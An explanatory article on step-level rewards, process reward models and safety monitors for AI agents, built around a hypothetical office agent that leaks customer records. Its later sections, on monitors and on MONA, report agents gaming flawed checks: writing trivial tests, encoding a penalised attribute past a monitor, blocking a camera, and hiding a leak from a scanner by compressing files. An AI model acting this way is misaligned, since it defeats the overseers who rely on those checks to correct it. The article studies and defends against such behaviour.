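In *TRACE*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in web research, where a failed run may begin with searches that found the key evidence. After each tool call, they measure the probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the correct answer, and they reward the call for any increase. Redundant searches get no reward, so the agent can't raise its total by adding them. On a test of difficult searches over a fixed set of documents, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 7.2 to 35.6. That comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much the step rewards contributed. The method also needs a known correct answer, and there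 isn't one for how to handle customer feedback safely.

### Outcome and process supervision

Outcome supervision trains a model on the final result alone, while process supervision trains it on judgments of the individual steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) made the first thorough comparison of the two for language models in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and primary-school maths problems, and had people check the reasoning behind correct answers.

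| Training | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating people's worked solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only, with a reward model choosing among 96 attempts | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating worked solutions, with the same selection | 14.8% | 4.4% |

Models trained in the two ways gave similar answers, but those trained with outcome supervision used more faulty reasoning to reach them. The size of the difference is uncertain, because the 12.4 percent in the third row falls to 2.1 percent if both raters have to agree that a step is wrong and rises to 22.8 percent if one is enough.

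The right-hand column is more relevant to safety. A company that checks only whether the customer feedback arrived would not notice that the agent had copied raw records along the way.

A *process reward model* learns to judge steps, so that people don't have to read every run. To train theirs, Uesato and colleagues asked people to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. They treated the steps before it as correct and the rest as incorrect. In 2023, Lightman and colleagues published *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with a dataset of human judgments on about 800,000 steps in 75,000 maths solutions. According to *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), it led to much of the later work on process reward models.

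Uesato and colleagues also trained a reward model on outcomes, labeling every step in a solution by whether the final answer was correct. To their surprise, its predictions agreed more closely with people's judgments of the steps than with the outcome labels it was trained on. They caution that this may be specific to their dataset. In simple arithmetic, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model has to detect wrong steps to predict whether the answer is correct. The office agent's mistakes before it picks an address are harmless at least half the time, so its step and outcome labels would differ much more.

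### When a process reward model is a safety critic

A process reward model trained on outcome labels estimates the probability of eventual success after each step, which is called a value in reinforcement learning. Developers can get more precise labels by sampling several continuations from each step and recording how many succeed. If they record violations instead, the model becomes a safety critic. The model predicts what this agent will do next, although the name "process reward model" suggests that it judges the step itself.

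Small differences in labelling change what the model learns. A common rule counts a step as good if at least one of its sampled continuations succeeds. With 16 continuations, this comes close to testing whether the agent *can* still succeed, which is what reachability values measure. The table shows three kinds of label for the leaking run.

| Label | Opening the raw records | Copying the data | Picking the external address |
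|---|---|---|---|
| Share of continuations that leak | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Does at least one of 16 continuations end safely? | Yes | Yes, almost always | No |
| Does a person consider the run correct so far, if raw data must not go into messages? | Yes | No | No |

The person's label in the last row doesn't depend on how often the agent leaks. If the agent learned to pick the internal list every time, the first-row values for opening and copying would fall to zero, but copying the data would still break the rule. Training on human judgments can therefore correct a habit before it causes harm, but it can also penalise a harmless habit if the rule is too strict.

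### Promise and progress

Agents' actions are harder to mark as right or wrong than steps in a calculation. An agent that clicks the wrong button on a website can go back, and one that leaves a page to log in has moved away from its goal but has to do so before it can post a comment. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, therefore judge each action by two quantities. *Promise* is the probability of success after the action. *Progress* is the change in that probability since the previous action:

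progress = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

They train one model to predict both promise and progress. For violations, the promise of the office agent's three choices would become the risks 0.3, 0.5 and 1. Progress would become the increases in risk, which are 0.15, 0.2 and 0.5, with the first measured from the starting risk of 0.15. These increases are the critic's advantages.

The match depends on actions having predictable results. Suppose the agent opens a file labelled "aggregate", an action with a risk of 0.05, and finds customer names in it, which raises the risk to 0.3. If the agent then copies the names, the risk rises to 0.5. The formula attributes 0.45 to copying, although 0.25 of that came from the mislabelled file.

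Sampling continuations from every step takes a lot of computation, so Xi and colleagues estimate the labels from complete runs by temporal differences, with a λ of 0.95. Sampling used 1.5 to 2.8 times as many tokens and gave worse results. They tested the reward model by using it to guide a search in which the agent considers several actions at each step and keeps the most promising. On an online shopping task, a 3-billion-parameter agent succeeded 76 percent of the time with AgentPRM and 57 percent with a reward model that scores only outcomes. Each test had only about 100 tasks, but the advantage also appeared on most of the other tasks and model sizes. When they used AgentPRM as the reward in reinforcement learning, the agent improved more steadily than with the other reward models.

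Agents that send emails or delete files make sampling harder still, because nobody can undo the action and try another continuation. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, avoid both sampling and labels. They compare a model that has been through reinforcement learning with the model it started from, and prove that under certain conditions

A(s, a) = β · log(π_trained(a | s) / π_start(a | s))

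where β measures how strongly training held the model near its starting point. If training raised the probability of the internal list from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, the logarithm is 0.59 for the internal list and −1.61 for the external address. The formula is exact only for a perfectly trained policy. In tests, it picked successful runs more reliably than several purpose-built reward models, and it located errors in multi-agent runs nearly as well as a method trained to do so. But it recovers only the goal the model was trained on. If no one penalised leaks during training, the two models may be equally likely to cause them, and the score for a leaking action would be zero.

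### Credit in hindsight

*Hindsight credit assignment*, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, looks back from the outcome. It asks how much more likely an action was in runs that ended this way than in runs generally:

ρ = h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s)

π is the agent's usual probability of taking the action, and h is the action's probability among the runs that reached the outcome. A ratio of 1 means the action and the outcome are unrelated. Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026) prove in *GraphHCA* that when actions have predictable results, the ratio equals the outcome's probability after the action divided by its probability before. Hindsight credit and values therefore contain the same information, but hindsight credit divides the two probabilities, while the value-based method subtracts one from the other.

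| Choice | Increase in risk | Ratio, given a leak | Ratio, given a safe ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the raw records | 0.15 | 2 | 0.82 |
| Copying the data | 0.20 | 1.67 | 0.71 |
| Picking the external address | 0.50 | 2 | 0 |

A developer has to choose which outcome to look back from, and the choice changes which step gets the largest penalty. If the developer looks back from the leak, opening the raw records and picking the external address are equally important, because each doubled the risk. The external address stands out when the developer looks back from a safe ending, because no safe run contains it.

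Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, were the first to apply the idea to language-model agents. Their method, HCAPO, shows the model how a successful run ended and measures the probability it then assigns to each of its earlier actions. Actions that are likely in hindsight get more credit, on top of the usual GRPO score. The extra calculation takes about 8 percent of the training time.

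Compared with GRPO alone, HCAPO raised a 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 77.6 to 91.4 percent on simulated household tasks and from 66.1 to 73.8 percent on online shopping. The agent also needed fewer steps to shop, about 5.8 instead of 7.8. An earlier method, GiGPO, scored 90.8 and 72.8 percent on the same tests, so judging steps in hindsight isn't clearly better than other ways of judging them.

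HCAPO would need two changes before a developer could use it to assign blame. It multiplies the ratio by the reward, so if a failed run has a reward of 0, every step in it gets a hindsight value of 0. The developer would have to look back from the leak and assign it a penalty. HCAPO also divides each action's hindsight probability by the average over the run, instead of by the agent's usual probability for that action, so an action that was always obvious can get a high score. In the office agent's leaking run, all three choices are certain in hindsight, so HCAPO would give each a ratio of 1 instead of 2, 1.67 and 2.

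GiGPO compares actions that different runs took from the same state. Suppose ten runs of the office agent reach the state where the records are open. Six copy the data, and three of those leak it. The other four redact the data, and none leak it. The average leak rate from this state is 30 percent, so copying is 20 points worse than average and redacting is 30 points better. GRPO would compare both with the average from the start of the task. But two runs of a real agent seldom reach exactly the same state. GraphHCA merges the matching states it finds into a graph and passes outcomes back through it. On the household tasks, this raised success by up to 4.7 percentage points over the best other step-level method.

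### How well models judge steps

If a language model scores the steps, training depends on how often its scores are right. Fan and colleagues collected 1,000 runs by tool-using agents, on tasks including web research and customer service, and had two experts label each of the 8,509 steps. A step gets +1 if it is correct and helpful, 0 if it is reasonable but makes little difference, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful, for example because it breaks a policy. Later steps that depend on a mistake also get −1 until the agent corrects it. The experts agreed on 89 percent of steps.

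The best of 20 models, a version of Gemini 3 Flash, matched the experts' labels on 81.6 percent of steps. It identified the first error, or correctly found none, in only 65.8 percent of runs. These models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better. The two strongest models that Fan and colleagues examined in detail labeled steps correct too often and had trouble telling harmless exploration from mistakes. Training that relied on such a judge would leave many harmful steps unpunished and reward some of them.

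If developers combine step scores by rewarding the share of correct steps, they could teach an agent to give up. One of the weakest agents had a fairly high share of correct steps because it gave up early on hard tasks and so made fewer mistakes afterwards.

Step scores can still add information to a judgment of the outcome. Fan and colleagues had judge models choose the best of eight attempts at each research question. The best judge chose correctly 56.6 percent of the time using only the predicted outcome and 64.2 percent when it also used its step scores. The percentages imply a test of only 53 questions, so the gain is about four questions.

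### Training a monitor

Two recent methods use step-level judgments for safety. Both train a monitor that checks an agent's proposed actions, and neither changes the agent.

StepSafe uses three landmarks: when a risk becomes visible, when the agent breaks the policy, and the last point at which intervention can prevent the harm. It gives the monitor a different score at each stage.

| Stage of the run | Continue | Ask | Stop |
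|---|---|---|---|
| Before the risk is visible, or in a safe run | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, policy not yet broken | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| The step that breaks the policy | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| Between that step and the last chance | −1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Last chance to prevent the harm | −1 | −1 | +1 |

If one step is both the policy violation and the last chance, the bottom row applies.

The monitor gives several responses to the same proposed action after the same history, and training compares each response's score with the average of the others. Suppose the company's rule is that raw data must not go into messages. When the office agent tries to open the raw records, the monitor responds four times, choosing to continue twice, ask once and stop once. Asking scores 1.5 above the average of the other responses, stopping scores 0.83 above, and each decision to continue scores 1.17 below. These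 differences don't change if the monitor later misses the leak, so training doesn't penalize a good early decision for a later mistake. A monitor can judge the same recorded action as often as needed, whereas an acting agent would need a fresh copy of its environment for each alternative.

Most steps in the recorded runs are harmless, so Gu and colleagues give the harmless steps the same total weight as the steps that call for intervention. In a second part of the training, the model also learns from explanations of the violations and from rules about its own past false alarms.

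Youden's J summarises the results. It is the percentage of unsafe runs that the monitor flags plus the percentage of safe runs that it does not flag, minus 100. A monitor that flags runs at random scores 0, and a perfect one scores 100.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs left alone | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 80.0% | 53.0 |
| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 74.8% | 54.4 |
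| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% | 46.2 |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% | 30.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% | 66.6 |

StepSafe scores 53.0, compared with 46.2 for StepGuard, the best earlier monitor with downloadable weights. ShieldAgent stops almost all harm but also interrupts two thirds of the safe runs. General-purpose models from large companies still do better than either version of StepSafe, though they are presumably much larger and cost more to run at every step.

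Comparing responses at the same point accounts for only part of StepSafe's lead. In a separate test without the other training stages, this comparison produced a J of 41.2, while giving the monitor's whole run a single score produced 39.6. With the same-point comparison, the monitor missed fewer violations but interrupted more safe runs. Two other step-level methods did worse than the whole-run score, at 34.8 and 38.8. One let the many routine steps dominate training, and the other credited decisions for what happened later. Judging individual steps therefore does not help if the method compares the wrong things.

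*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds the comparison into the training data. A program generates an unsafe run with one designated risky action, keeps everything before that action, and writes two safe versions of the rest. In one the agent refuses, and in the other it notices the risk and finishes the task another way. The office agent, for example, might open the raw records in all three versions, then copy them in the first, refuse to continue in the second, and redact them before copying in the third. Because the task and earlier steps are the same, the monitor has to learn to distinguish the versions by the action itself. The program also generates harmless runs that use the same tools, so that the monitor doesn't treat a tool as dangerous just because it often appears in unsafe runs.

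During training, StepGuard gives more weight to whichever group of actions, safe or unsafe, the monitor currently judges less accurately. This reduced the accuracy gap between the two groups from 13 to 8 percentage points.

StepGuard cut the average success rate of attacks by 77.3 percent on two tests that use hidden instructions to try to hijack an agent, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 2.8 percentage points. The trade-off was worse on AgentHarm, a test that includes openly malicious requests. The score for harmful behaviour fell from 22.8 to 3.4, but completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 70.9 to 52.8 percent. Zheng and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the monitor.

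### Training the agent itself

If an agent keeps trying to email raw records, its monitor has to catch every attempt. Training the agent with step-level safety penalties could stop these attempts. For the office agent, a developer could use the critic's advantages as penalties for the three risky choices. Redacting the data would receive a credit of 0.3. Checking the recipient's name would receive 0, even in a run that leaks data, because it doesn't change the risk. The developer would have to update these numbers as the agent learned.

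The experiments with TraCeS and SQRL are direct evidence that training on step-level judgments works for simulated robots. For language models, AgentPRM, HCAPO and TRACE all train the acting agent with step-level scores, but the scores measure success at the task rather than safety. RUBAS, a 2026 method from Gu and colleagues, trains the agent for safety but scores complete runs against several criteria. One other set of experiments trains acting language models on step-level judgments to prevent misbehaviour, and its results challenge the idea of passing outcomes back to earlier steps at all.

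### Foresight from outcomes or from an overseer

Most of the methods above pass information about the outcome back to earlier steps, which is how an agent learns foresight. The main advantage of this approach is that nobody has to understand in advance why an action is good or bad. An overseer who had never watched the office agent might see no problem with opening the raw records, but the recorded outcomes show that three in ten such runs leak. In its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo made a move that top players first thought was a blunder and later called brilliant. A program that had learned only moves its overseers approved of would probably not have played it.

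*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) points out that this worked because the rules of Go define winning exactly. If the measure of the outcome is flawed, passing it back teaches the agent to exploit the flaw, possibly over several steps. Suppose the company detects leaks with a scanner that can't read compressed files. An agent that compresses the raw records early in the run and emails them later gets a perfect safety score. A critic trained on the scanner's results would credit the compression with lowering the risk. Compressing a file looks harmless, so an overseer might never notice what the agent had learned.

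MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", stops the backward flow. The two approaches choose actions to maximise different totals:

- Ordinary reinforcement learning: r(s, a) + expected later rewards
- MONA: r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer can be a person, a model or a long investigation, but must not use what happened after the action. The agent still learns to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful. In the scanner example, compressing the records would earn credit only if the overseer saw a good reason for it.

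Without the overseer's approval, MONA would be equivalent to training with a discount factor of 0, and the office agent would learn nothing from its leak because the queue would get all the blame. The overseer therefore has to foresee that a message to an external address will leak. If the overseer also knows how the agent tends to behave, its scores for earlier steps can match the critic's. Otherwise, opening the raw records gets no penalty.

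The distinction between outcome and process supervision doesn't determine which rewards MONA allows. A process reward model trained on sampled continuations scores each step, but MONA excludes it because the scores depend on how those continuations ended. A model trained on people's judgments of the steps is acceptable as long as they judge without seeing how the run ended. Uesato and colleagues had already trained one of their models in a similar way. It proposed 96 versions of each step and kept the one with the best process score, ignoring the final answer.

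Farquhar and colleagues prove that training gives a MONA agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent does have an incentive to influence the current approval, for example by making a bad action look good. MONA therefore doesn't prevent exploitation that takes only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. It also doesn't guarantee that an agent won't pursue a multi-step exploit for some other reason.

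They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings:

- *Writing tests.* A language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. The score for the tests covers whether they are valid and correct, but not whether they are thorough. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same correct output, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but the code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The MONA model had a lower measured reward and wrote better code.
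- *Reviewing loans.* A model rewrites a loan application and then decides whether to approve it. The applicant's nationality predicts repayment, but a monitor penalises any mention of it. Ordinary training taught the model to encode the nationality in a way that the monitor missed, and MONA did not.
- *Moving blocks.* A simple agent earns a reward for pushing one block into a hole while a camera watches. Under ordinary training, it learned to block the camera and push in a second block. With MONA, it pushed in one.

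The loan experiment illustrates a general risk, which is that training an agent against a judge can make the judge's verdicts less informative.

In the first two settings, ordinary training already gave a separate reward for each step, so step-level rewards alone did not prevent the exploits. When Farquhar and colleagues let approval depend on outcomes, multi-step exploits could appear again. Better foresight from the overseer improved results, but even noisy foresight could work well.

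All three settings were built to contain a multi-step exploit, and the two with language models last only two steps. They show that MONA can remove this kind of misbehaviour, but they don't show how well an overseer could judge the steps in a 64-turn agent run, many of which have no obvious purpose when the agent takes them.

The restriction that makes MONA safer also limits its performance, because the agent won't learn any strategy that the overseer can't understand, whether harmful or excellent. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for future systems whose strategies people can't reliably evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of January 2025, because they thought those systems could do only limited harm.

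Whether a developer should train on outcomes or on an overseer's judgments depends largely on which the agent could manipulate more easily. A robot's fall is hard to disguise, so using it to penalize earlier steps is fairly safe. A leak that only a scanner can detect is easier to hide, so the case for an overseer's judgment is stronger, even if the overseer misses some of the early steps that a critic would have found.
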